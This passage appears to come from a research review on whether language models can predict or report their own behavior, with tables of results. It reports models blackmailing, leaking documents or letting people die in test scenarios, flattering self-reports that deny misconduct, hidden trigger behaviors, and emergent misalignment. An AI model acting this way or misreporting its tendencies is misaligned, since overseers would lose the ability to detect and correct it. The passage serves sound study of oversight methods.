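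This is hard to explain if training merely teaches a model to treat "you" as a reference to itself, because other questions about "you" should then have become easier too. A defender could reply that self-simulation helps only when the answer is a property of a short response, and many of these tests require something else. That reply is consistent with the proposed mechanism, but it makes the special knowledge much narrower, since a model could work out its answer to a short question and still have no special knowledge of its goals.

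Evans accepted much of this. He agreed with Filan that the results show "signs of life", but worried that models may not be able to do much better. His main criticism was that the questions were narrow and far from the ones that matter, such as what a model's goals are. But he noted that models have often turned out to have abilities that early attempts failed to bring out. The GPT-4 models did better than GPT-3.5, and he thought newer models might succeed where these had failed.

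### Training models to explain their own computations

A model with special access to its internal states might be able to describe those states directly, as well as the answers they lead to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model.

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that becomes active for a recognizable kind of input, such as the names of cities. The researchers inserted a feature into the explaining model's input and asked that model to describe what the feature represents. They then used another model to score how similar the description was to an existing label.

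They also had the explaining model predict whether the target's answer would change, and to what, if part of the target's internal activity were altered. For example, the target might complete "Paris is the capital of" with part of its activity replaced by activity from "Rome is the capital of".

The remaining question was how hints affected the target's answers. The target answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A", and the explaining model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

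For each question, the table compares a trained copy of the target with a trained model from another family and with the target before training. Scores in the first row measure similarity to the label, out of 100, and scores in the other rows are the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

| Question | Target | Trained copy of the target | Trained outside model | Untrained target |
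| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does this feature represent? | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| What would altered activity do? | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| What would removing the hint do? | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

The models also learned to explain themselves from fewer examples. With 0.8% of the available features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on four measures of feature description. Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

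In the feature results, however, two close relatives of the target, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, described the target's features as well as the target itself did, with scores of 77.0 and 77.1. "Special knowledge of itself" therefore isn't quite the right description of these results. Li and colleagues found that an explaining model did better when its internal activity was more similar to the target's.

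Part of the advantage may therefore be a matter of format. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B represents information in vectors of a different size, so it needed an extra component to translate the target's features. When it learned the translation from a random start, it scored 63.9. When the researchers first trained the component to match the two models' activity, the score rose to 74.1. (Similarity between the predictor and the target is also the basis of a broader objection to Binder and colleagues' results.)

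Format can't explain the 25-point gap on hints, because the explaining model saw only text in that test. The hints question is also the one most like a self-prediction, yet the result contrasts with the sycophancy test, where the observer did slightly better than the model itself. The results may differ because of the observers used. GPT-4o was more capable than the Llama it was predicting, whereas Li and colleagues' main comparison on hints used a single outside model about the same size as the target. A stronger observer might have closed some of the gap on hints.

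Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change. Asking the untrained model whether a hint had influenced it would therefore have greatly understated how often hints did.

Li and colleagues trained only the explaining model and left the target unchanged, so the trained Qwen predicts the behavior of Qwen as it was before the training. This could be an advantage for a developer investigating the original model's goal, because training that model to talk about itself might change the goal. But training the explaining model requires correct answers. Researchers can get them for hints by removing the hints, while nobody has a set of correctly labeled goals. Binder and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that models may have to learn on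 questions whose answers people can check, then generalize to questions whose answers people can't check.

### Explanations that help an observer

The evidence so far comes from models trained to describe themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests 18 models without that training, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explained its answer. A different model, the predictor, then guessed the first model's answer to a similar question with one or two details of the profile changed. The study compares the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation on 7,000 pairs of questions.

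Its measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations contained information about how the models would behave.

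Any sensible explanation of the same answer might help, so that gain alone doesn't require special access. When the researchers substituted explanations by models from other families, the gain fell in every family they tested. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3 (35.0% with its own explanations and 33.2% with another model's) and largest for GPT-5 (35.9% and 31.7%). Some models might have had an advantage because they could see the reasoning they had written before answering, but the Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning, and the gain was still larger with their own explanations.

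The effect is consistent but small. Explanations by other models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so any capable model that knew the original answer could have supplied most of what a model's own explanations conveyed. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without an explanation, an extra gain of 3 points, measured as a share of the 30% it gets wrong, amounts to about one more correct prediction in 100.

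The study also measured the models' explanations of answers they had given, not their predictions of what they would do. Most of the questions came from tables of data about patients, employees or bank customers, and the models had no obvious reason to hide how they decided. Even so, between 5% and 15% of explanations were misleading enough that all five of the study's predictors guessed wrong.

Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A predictor relying on the stated principle would have wrongly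 expected it to continue straight again.

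## The case that self-predictions describe AI assistants in general

In the experiments by Binder and colleagues, Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them. This may be only because one model predicts another well to the extent that the two are alike, and every model is most like itself. Some skeptics go further and argue that a model asked about its own behavior mostly answers from a general picture of how AI assistants behave, and adds little about itself.

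### The similarity objection

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested the first explanation on 21 open models from four families. Some pairs of models were nearly identical, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers their training started from, while others had little in common. None of the models had been trained to predict itself.

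The researchers chose grammar because a model's preference between sentences can be measured directly and compared with the model's answers. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence. When two sentences differ in one feature, and only one is grammatical, the model's direct preference is the difference between their log probabilities. The researchers also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and calculated its stated preference from the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies.

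They then paired every model A with every model B, including A itself, and measured how closely A's stated preferences followed B's direct preferences. If A can access its own probabilities, its stated preferences should follow those probabilities more closely than they follow the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

They found no such advantage. In the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be useful, no correlation between stated and direct preferences exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A's stated preferences did not fit its own probabilities significantly better than they fit those of a twin or of another model in the same family. The fit was significantly worse only for unrelated models, by about 0.03. A second experiment, in which models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings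 of words, where shared knowledge of the right answer couldn't explain agreement between models.

Song and colleagues also adjusted for how similar each pair's direct preferences were, and found no extra advantage when A and B were the same model. But this adjustment could hide real introspection. Suppose A's stated preferences are a noisy copy of its own probabilities and correlate with them at 0.25. If B's probabilities correlate with A's at 0.8, and the noise is unrelated to B, then A's stated preferences will correlate with B's probabilities at 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Because the correlation falls in proportion to similarity, A's fit to itself lies exactly on the trend and shows no extra advantage, even though A's stated preferences came from its own probabilities.

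The unadjusted comparison avoids this problem. Models in the same family had detectably different probabilities from A's, but A's stated preferences fit their probabilities about as well as its own. This is weak evidence against the stated preferences being even a noisy copy of A's probabilities, because with correlations this low, the expected drop in fit for other models would be small and easy to miss.

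The researchers acknowledge that larger or closed models might succeed where these failed. Their models also had no practice at the task, whereas Binder and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of examples. But Binder and colleagues didn't make the comparison the objection raises. Their observers came from other model families or generations, and they never trained a near twin of Llama to predict Llama. When Li and colleagues tested how well close relatives of a model could describe its features, the relatives did as well as the model itself.

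### What should count as privileged

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's knowledge of itself should count as special only if the model beats a strong observer. The paper responds to a proposal by Comșa and Shanahan, who count a model as introspecting if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description.

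In their counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require a process that gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than a third party could get by any process using the same amount of computation or less.

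They applied this standard to sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Four models, two versions each of GPT-4 and Gemini, wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second test, each model also judged sentences by the other models. It was no more accurate about its own temperature than about theirs, and no better than chance at either.

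This test was hard to pass because temperature affects the choice of token after the network has computed its probabilities, and the network can detect the setting only from the text. A learned goal affects the computation itself, so failing this test is weak evidence about whether a model could report such a goal.

The definition is more useful than the experiment because it makes computation part of the comparison. Asking Llama for the second character of its answer takes about as much computation as letting Llama answer, and a third party who lets it answer gets the character for certain. A strict reading of the definition would exclude many of the predictions that Binder and colleagues tested, even if self-simulation worked perfectly. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite those experiments as evidence of privileged access. Under the definition, self-prediction is most valuable where running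 the model is slow, expensive or impossible.

### Asking about "you" and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar included several such cases in the broadest test of self-prediction so far. Their September 2026 preprint covers nine behavioral tests, ranging from exam questions to long tasks in which a model uses tools and may break rules. They tested six small and mid-size models once each and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without written reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

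A condition might be an exam subject such as law, and the measured rate might be how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user objects. The researchers wrote down their main claims before scoring the final set of conditions. They also excluded one whole test, on blackmail and similar misconduct, from the conditions they used to tune the wording of the questions.

The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A negative bias means that the predictions were too low.

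| Who or what supplies the prediction | Information supplied | Correlation | Signed bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 | −0.19 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 | −0.07 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | |
| An outside analyst, about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 | |
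| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test items | +0.35 | −0.08 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | None needed | +0.53 | −0.01 |

With only a bare description of the situation, the models predicted poorly (+0.04). Their predictions improved to +0.24 when they saw the exact items. To find out why, Blandfort and Pawar told the small models how the test worked and what counted as the behavior, without showing any items. This did not help, so the useful information was in the items.

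The generic-subject question gave slightly better predictions than the question about "you" on the same items, with a correlation of +0.28. It should have given worse ones if the models were drawing on knowledge of themselves. In a direct comparison, the question about "you" trailed by 0.03 (95% interval from 0.10 behind to 0.03 ahead), so any advantage from asking about "you" is probably small.

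One objection is that the original descriptions addressed the model as "you" throughout, so it might have imagined itself in the situation and reported the result as a fact about AI in general. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person for the six smaller models, the self-question scored +0.37 and the generic question +0.38 on the tuning conditions.

Information about the model could also leak because reading a test item engages the model's own processing, whichever model the question is about. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this when they asked models to predict how other named models would behave on exam questions. The answers fit the behavior of the model giving them (+0.28) better than the behavior of the model they were supposed to describe (+0.21). This looks like a weak form of self-simulation, so the generic-subject question doesn't completely remove information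 about the model answering it.

Another comparison avoids that problem. Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers about itself against every model's measured behavior. On the final test conditions, the answers correlated on average at +0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behavior of other models. (These averages leave out models that gave the same prediction for every condition, because identical predictions can't be ranked.) If the answers contained much information about the individual model, the gap should have been wider than 0.02.

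That is also a fairer comparison than the +0.35 for other models' answers about themselves. Averaging many models' answers cancels some of their individual errors, so the average would probably be more accurate than one model's answers even if each model's answers contained a little information specific to that model. Still, the other models' average predicted the target's behavior better than the target's own answers did, even though the other models were describing themselves.

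Models also showed no advantage in interpreting their own records. Given a model's measured rates in some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst used throughout, predicted the model's remaining rates better than the model itself did. Claude Sonnet 4 might have been better at reading data, so the researchers also had the six smaller models read one another's records as well as their own. These models scored +0.24 with their own records and +0.25 with the others'.

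The last row of the table, +0.53, comes from measuring the other models on the same conditions without asking any model anything. Blandfort and Pawar do not expect self-prediction to beat this figure. They use it to estimate how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the model-specific share of the real variation is

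share = 1 − (r / c)²

For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. On exam accuracy, the share was only about 0.04 because the models found the same subjects hard, which left almost nothing for self-knowledge to add. But on a customer-service test in which an airline passenger demands something the policy forbids, it was about 0.97. The generic question did well overall partly because the models behave alike in some of these tests.

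### "I would not"

The word "you" made the answers more flattering. In the six tests where a high rate means bad behavior, models gave rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they saw only a description, and 0.09 lower when they saw the items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher rates than they gave AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the claims they wrote down in advance, but the intervals around the 0.15 and 0.09 differences exclude zero by a wide margin.

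The two questions seem to prompt different kinds of answers. Models often answered the question about "you" with a policy, saying they would not do it and so the rate was zero, but more often estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents. In the rewording experiment, 72% of answers to the published self-question were exactly 0, compared with 49% when the researchers changed only the question's subject.

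The generic question doesn't always give a better estimate. On a test that offered more points for a wrong exam answer, models given only a description understated their own rate by 0.02 when asked about themselves, but overstated it by 0.31 when asked about AI in general. Across all nine tests, the generic question had less bias, partly because its overestimates and underestimates canceled out, but its average error was slightly larger (0.24 against 0.23 with the items shown, and 0.27 against 0.25 without).

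In Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, a model working through a company's email faces a threat to its goal and may respond by blackmailing someone, leaking confidential documents or letting someone die. Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the complete scenarios, including the emails, and the models still almost always predicted a rate of zero. Five of the twelve entries, including both versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, never did any of these things in 480 trials each, so zero was correct for them. It was badly wrong for the other seven, with measured rates as high as 85% in some of the lethal scenarios.

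Here, watching the models worked better than asking them to predict their own behavior. Their behavior in substitute scenarios written by another model correlated with the real rates at +0.56, compared with +0.18 for item-informed self-prediction. Surprisingly, the correlation fell to +0.27 when the scenario writer could see the original scenarios. The resulting scenarios had the right email format but rarely recreated the pressure that led to the misconduct.

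Describing a behavior more explicitly could make the denial worse. On the test with extra points for wrong answers, one small Gemini model predicted an average rate of 75% when the description was loose. When the description stated that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points, its average prediction fell to zero.

Perhaps the models could identify the riskier conditions but didn't report them. The researchers tested this with a list experiment, a survey technique that lets people admit to something indirectly. They asked the model how many behaviors on a list it would do, but not which ones, and then asked again with the sensitive behavior added to the list. If the average count rises from 2.1 to 2.5, the implied rate for the added behavior is 40%.

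The rates inferred this way had an average correlation of 0.00 with the measured rates (interval −0.09 to +0.10). The experiment, which covered six small models and four tests, suggests that embarrassment alone doesn't explain the failure. But a model that was deliberately misreporting could also adjust its counts, and the researchers say they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

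### Larger models and trained models

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that frontier models have more self-knowledge than smaller models. On the four tests suitable for the comparison, the average correlation between bare self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models. When the models were shown the test items, the averages were +0.36 for the frontier models and +0.32 for the smaller ones. The frontier models' predictions also fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own, so any advantage they had seems to reflect a better understanding of AI assistants in general.

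Scale may still make a difference, because the interval around the 0.02 runs from −0.12 to +0.17, which is wide enough to include a real improvement. Blandfort and Pawar had hoped to rule out an advantage of 0.05 or more, and report that they could not. Across the twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to have better bare self-reports (a correlation of +0.48), but with so few entries, a trend of that size could easily arise by chance. The trend disappeared when the models saw the items.

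They also tried to teach each of four models about its own yes-saying habit, using records of that model's behavior. The habit is how much more often a model endorses something when endorsing it requires a "yes" than when it requires a "no". Models differ a good deal in this habit, so knowing how AI assistants generally behave is little help in predicting it.

All four models learned to predict the habit better, but the training also changed it. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at +0.95 with its behavior before training and at +0.85 with its behavior afterward, so they partly described its old behavior. Llama-3.3-70B's behavior changed the most, but according to the paper's table, its predictions fit the new behavior better than the old. A developer who scored either trained model against records from before training would get the wrong accuracy.

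Training can also make a model easier to predict without giving it self-knowledge. After Llama was trained on its records, the correlation between its bare self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22 on decisions about loans, jobs and parole. But the correlation between other models' behavior and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical. Only the remaining 0.09 might be specific to Llama. Training on the records didn't consistently improve results on the other tests.

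Blandfort and Pawar then used Binder and colleagues' method to train models on 30,000 questions about properties of single responses. Llama's accuracy on those questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, which replicated the earlier result. But the average correlation for its bare self-reports hardly changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

The researchers hypothesize that this happens because the two kinds of information are stored differently. When a model reads a prompt, its network computes something about the coming response, and training can connect a prediction to that computation. A rate across many situations results from the whole network, and may not be present anywhere when the model processes one question. In that case, the model could only memorize the rates it had seen, or work through many cases and count.

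A developer therefore can't treat a model's success at predicting single responses as evidence that it can describe its general behavior. The developer would have to give it one discriminating scenario at a time and add up the answers.

### How much these results rule out

A defender of special knowledge could say that this tests something Binder and colleagues never claimed, since they asked about single responses rather than a rate across situations. This is a good reply to the +0.04 for bare self-reports, but a weaker one to the +0.24, because in that method the models predicted one item at a time and the researchers averaged up to 20 predictions per condition. The models hadn't been trained for the task, but the trained ones showed no consistent improvement at it either.

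Some items also didn't give the model everything it needed to predict its behavior. In the long tasks with tools, the model saw only the opening situation, and what happened later depended on many further steps. On the accuracy test, it had to predict its answer and also know whether that answer was right. Failures in these cases may have causes other than poor self-knowledge.

Small numbers of conditions are a more serious problem. The table gives the results of each test with the items shown.

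| Behavior | Conditions | About itself | About AI in general | Other models' behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 23 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 23 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 23 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Treating applicants differently by age, race or sex | 33 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
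| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Lying under pressure | 9 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Breaking airline policy for an insistent passenger | 7 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing the passenger over to a human | 7 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | 24 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |

With seven conditions and a true correlation near zero, one model's measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.4. Averaging over models helps only partly because they all face the same seven conditions. The two airline tests are among those with the most model-specific behavior, and the question about "you" has its largest lead there, 0.20 in each. That lead could be noise, and with only seven conditions it doesn't support a claim of self-knowledge. But the study is also least precise on these tests, where self-knowledge would have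 been most useful.

The forbidden-tool test is the strongest evidence against this view. Models almost always denied misconduct when asked about "you", but gave varied and fairly accurate answers to the generic question. Some of the generic question's overall lead therefore comes from models' reluctance to admit misconduct rather than from a lack of self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's item-informed answers predicted something about its behavior that other models' behavior did not. The effect was small, with an average partial correlation of +0.12 and an interval from +0.05 to +0.20. Most of it came from the tests of unequal treatment and of giving in to a user's objection. It might reflect self-knowledge or careful reading of the items, which could reveal something that the other models' average missed. Bare self-reports added nothing detectable.

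Models had shown stronger signs of self-knowledge on the tuning conditions, where their answers about exam accuracy and forbidden tools fit their own behavior noticeably better than other models' behavior. The researchers committed in advance to the prediction that this would happen again. On the final conditions, the advantage was +0.03 for accuracy and −0.11 for forbidden tools, so they had to report the prediction as a failure. Nine of their thirteen advance claims held, one held in part and three failed.

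### When a similar model would serve as well

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) interprets the results in a way that accommodates both Binder and colleagues and their critics. He accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling others, and attributes this to each model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions, the internal concepts it uses to process text. But he doesn't think the results show that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

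The distinction follows from his definition of introspective awareness. A model's description of an internal state must be accurate, depend on that state, and not be inferred from the model's own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state. A model that internally completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and then reports the second letter, "u", could meet the first three requirements. It has used its own concepts, but it needn't represent anything about how it arrived at "Fuji". A near twin has almost the same concepts, so it should predict almost as well.

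Lindsey tested for this kind of awareness by inserting concepts into a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed. The model showed some awareness, but it was highly unreliable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) weigh similar evidence in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models. They conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

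A developer who wants to know whether the assistant will mention the double-counted refunds may not care which of these explanations is right. If the predictions are accurate on scenarios the developer can run, and the ones the developer can't run are very similar, it doesn't matter whether the predictions come from awareness. The developer could just as reasonably ask another model, or use the generic question, if those were equally accurate.

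The source of the assistant's predictions matters once the developer relies on ones that nobody can check. If training made this assistant unusually eager for approval, predictions based on a general picture of AI assistants will be wrong about the refunds, even if they were right in every ordinary case. A prediction made by running the assistant's own processing could still be right.

A similar model can stand in for the assistant if it shares whatever causes the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behavior of a close peer when a developer can't measure the model itself. For example, an earlier version of the assistant, trained on the same kind of user ratings, might have a year of records showing how often it kept quiet about mistakes. Those records could be a better guide to the new version's behavior than its statements about itself, unless the behavior came from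 something new in the latest round of training.

Even a twin might be misleading, because when training supports two goals equally well, a different random start could lead to a different goal. The OLMo twins assigned very similar probabilities to sentences, but that doesn't show whether two assistants with the same training would both learn to seek approval. Before relying on a twin, the developer would need to compare the two assistants on discriminating scenarios.

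To find an unusual goal, a developer needs to compare a model's predictions about itself with its predictions about AI in general. If the assistant predicts that it would flatter a proud user more often than other AI systems would, the developer would want to know whether to believe it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this on the six smaller models. For each condition, they subtracted a model's generic answer from its answer about itself, and checked whether the difference correlated with how far the model's behavior departed from the other models' average. Across four versions of the questions, with and without the test items, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

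## The case for training models to report their tendencies directly

A developer who suspects that an assistant seeks approval could ask it about its tendencies directly instead of asking it to predict its behavior in specific scenarios. Bare self-reports correlated with behavior at only +0.04 in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, which asked each model where an ordinary tendency was stronger or weaker. But models do much better at describing a strong tendency they have just acquired through fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Researchers have also trained models to give such descriptions. If direct reports work, developers may not need to collect predictions one scenario at a time.

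### Describing a habit the training data never named

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 288 multiple-choice questions about money and prizes, such as a choice between a guaranteed $50 and a 50% chance of $100. They trained some copies on answers that always took the riskier option and others on answers that always took the safer one. They removed words such as "risk" and "safe", so the examples demonstrated the habit without describing it.

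When asked to describe its risk tolerance in one word, a risk-seeking model answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A risk-averse model always answered "cautious". GPT-4o without fine-tuning mostly answered "balanced" or "cautious".

That question reveals the subject. When the researchers asked only about the models' "attitude when choosing between two options", the risk-seeking models answered "bold" 52% of the time, compared with 3% for ordinary GPT-4o. But they also answered "decisive", already GPT-4o's most common answer, 39% of the time. In an indirect test, the researchers told the models that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked a trivia question. The risk-seeking models were more likely to answer in German.

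The models described the strength of their habit less accurately. This table compares their choices between pairs of lotteries with their ratings of their own appetite for risk.

| Fine-tuning | Average probability of taking the riskier lottery | Self-rating (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.56 | 2.9 |
| Risk-averse, 32 examples, one pass | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Risk-seeking, 32 examples, one pass | 0.98 | 57.4 |
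| Risk-seeking, 128 examples, one pass | 0.95 | 21.5 |

No particular self-rating is correct, because a rating isn't a frequency. Still, ordinary GPT-4o gave itself almost the same rating as a model that took the riskier lottery a tenth of the time, even though GPT-4o took it more than half the time. The two risk-seeking models gave themselves very different ratings despite behaving almost identically.

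Another comparison is more relevant to hidden goals. Betley and colleagues trained many models in two groups, one risk-seeking and one risk-averse. Models in the same group had the same training examples but different random seeds and learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model. Self-ratings still correlated with behavior within each group, at 0.45 in one and 0.67 in the other. Models that only summarized their training examples could not have produced these correlations, because the examples were the same for every model in a group. The intervals are wide, though, and the one for the 0.45 correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.74.

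The researchers also tested a behavior closer to a goal. In the game Make Me Say, one player tries to get the other to say a secret word, but isn't allowed to say it first. The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-4o on successful games in which the word was "bark", cutting off each conversation before anyone said it. The models scored over 0.9 on questions about which word they wanted the user to say. They did worse, though still better than the baseline, on questions about the aim of the game, such as choosing the best description of their goal from five options.

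Some results were noisier. Models trained to prefer whichever option contained more apples gave only a weak signal, even after ten passes through the data instead of three. The risk-seeking models also described other people, including the questioner's "friend Lucy", as risk-seeking, though less strongly than themselves. Adding examples of other people making ordinary choices almost eliminated this effect, even for people who weren't in the examples.

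### Hidden triggers

A proxy goal may show up only in certain situations, so it matters whether a model can report a conditional habit. Betley and colleagues trained models to pursue different secret words depending on a code in the user's message. They then asked, without showing the code, whether the model's behavior depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message. The models gave "yes" an average probability of 0.95. Models trained on the same conversations, but with codes unrelated to the secret word, gave it 0.75.

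The difference is real, but a "yes" is weak evidence. If we treat these averages as the chances of each answer, a "yes" multiplies the odds that a model has a trigger by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3, while a "no" divides them by five. A developer who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a trigger would raise that estimate to only about 1.3% after a "yes".

In a post about an expanded version of the work, Betley and colleagues report a significant difference in four of five settings. But when asked an open question, the models could name their trigger only after training on some examples in reverse order, with the behavior before the trigger. This fits a known weakness of language models, which often learn that A leads to B but can't get from B back to A. Similarly, the assistant with the budget spreadsheet might report that its honesty depends on something about the user but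 be unable to identify it as the user's pride.

### Misalignment that nobody described in the data

In those experiments, every training example showed the behavior that the model later described. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied a case where the behavior spread well beyond the examples. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful and, for example, endorses violence or gives dangerous advice. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse this.

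At each stage they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, sampling ten responses to each and keeping the most harmful. They asked the models to rate themselves as harmless or harmful in four formats, including the German-or-French method. They also asked hypothetical questions, such as what the model would prefer when its actions might cause harm as a side effect. These are closer to self-predictions, although most are too vague to run as actual tests.

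The study covers 15 models: three originals, six misaligned versions and six realigned ones. The models' self-ratings put them in much the same order as their measured harmfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation between their hypothetical choices and harmfulness was 0.90. The averages, which are on a scale from 0 to 1, are less reassuring than these correlations.

| Models | Measured harmfulness | Harmful choices in hypotheticals | Self-rated harmfulness |
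| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia, misaligned | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Trivia, realigned | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Code, misaligned | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Code, realigned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After realignment, the trivia models were still six times as harmful as the original models, whose harmfulness averaged 0.07, but their answers about themselves had largely returned to normal. The largest model's harmfulness fell to 0.18, while the two smaller ones still averaged about 0.55. A developer who checked the realignment by asking these models about themselves would have concluded that it had worked. Part of the gap between their answers and their behavior may come from scoring only the worst of ten responses, since a model could reasonably describe its usual behavior instead.

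### Did the description come with the character?

Vaugrante and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on misaligned data may teach a model to describe itself as misaligned without examining its own behavior. They take the self-ratings as evidence against this, because the ratings tracked measured harmfulness and fell after realignment. But the trivia models' ratings fell much further than their harmfulness did, so a model's description of itself can differ from its behavior.

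A commenter on the post by Betley and colleagues made the same objection to the gambling experiments. A language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and training it on risky choices may shift it toward imitating people who take risks, who tend to say that they do. One of the researchers replied that the game Make Me Say must be extremely rare in the training data. The commenter answered that characters who want someone else to say something are not unusual.

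Other results show that the underlying change can be small. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that one steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity, can reproduce the whole effect. The patterns were specific to each topic, and there was no sign of a universal one for self-awareness. Lindsey cites a similar finding as evidence that models describe their tendencies partly by introspection. That finding fits the other explanation equally well, because a pattern that stands for "risky" would push both the model's choices and its words in that direction.

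An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes, is harder to explain by imitation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to make decisions using randomly generated weights, which no familiar character would have. For example, a model might count one attribute of an option twice as heavily as another. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

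The objection matters for proxy goals because characters differ in how they describe themselves. Villains and gamblers in stories often admit what they are, but someone who flatters people to win their approval is more likely to claim to be supportive. A model that had taken on that character would probably make the same claim.

It may also be harder to teach models unflattering information about themselves. When Betley and colleagues trained models to pursue one secret word as themselves and another as a fictional system called Quanta-Lingua, the models seemed to learn facts about Quanta-Lingua more easily. The researchers suspect this is because the models had preconceptions about themselves and almost none about Quanta-Lingua.

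### Introspection adapters

If models have this information but rarely report it, training might bring it out. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, do this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers can attach to a model while leaving the original weights unchanged. The method works as follows:

1. Take one base model, in most experiments Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tune hundreds of copies, each with a known behavior. One downplays fire risks, for example, and another adds errors when asked to fix spelling.
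2. Write a first-person description of each behavior, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm."
3. Attach the same adapter to all the copies. Ask each copy general questions about its unusual characteristics, and adjust only the adapter until each copy gives its own description.
4. Use the adapter on copies held out from that training, have another model score the reports for accuracy, and train the adapter to prefer accurate reports to false ones.
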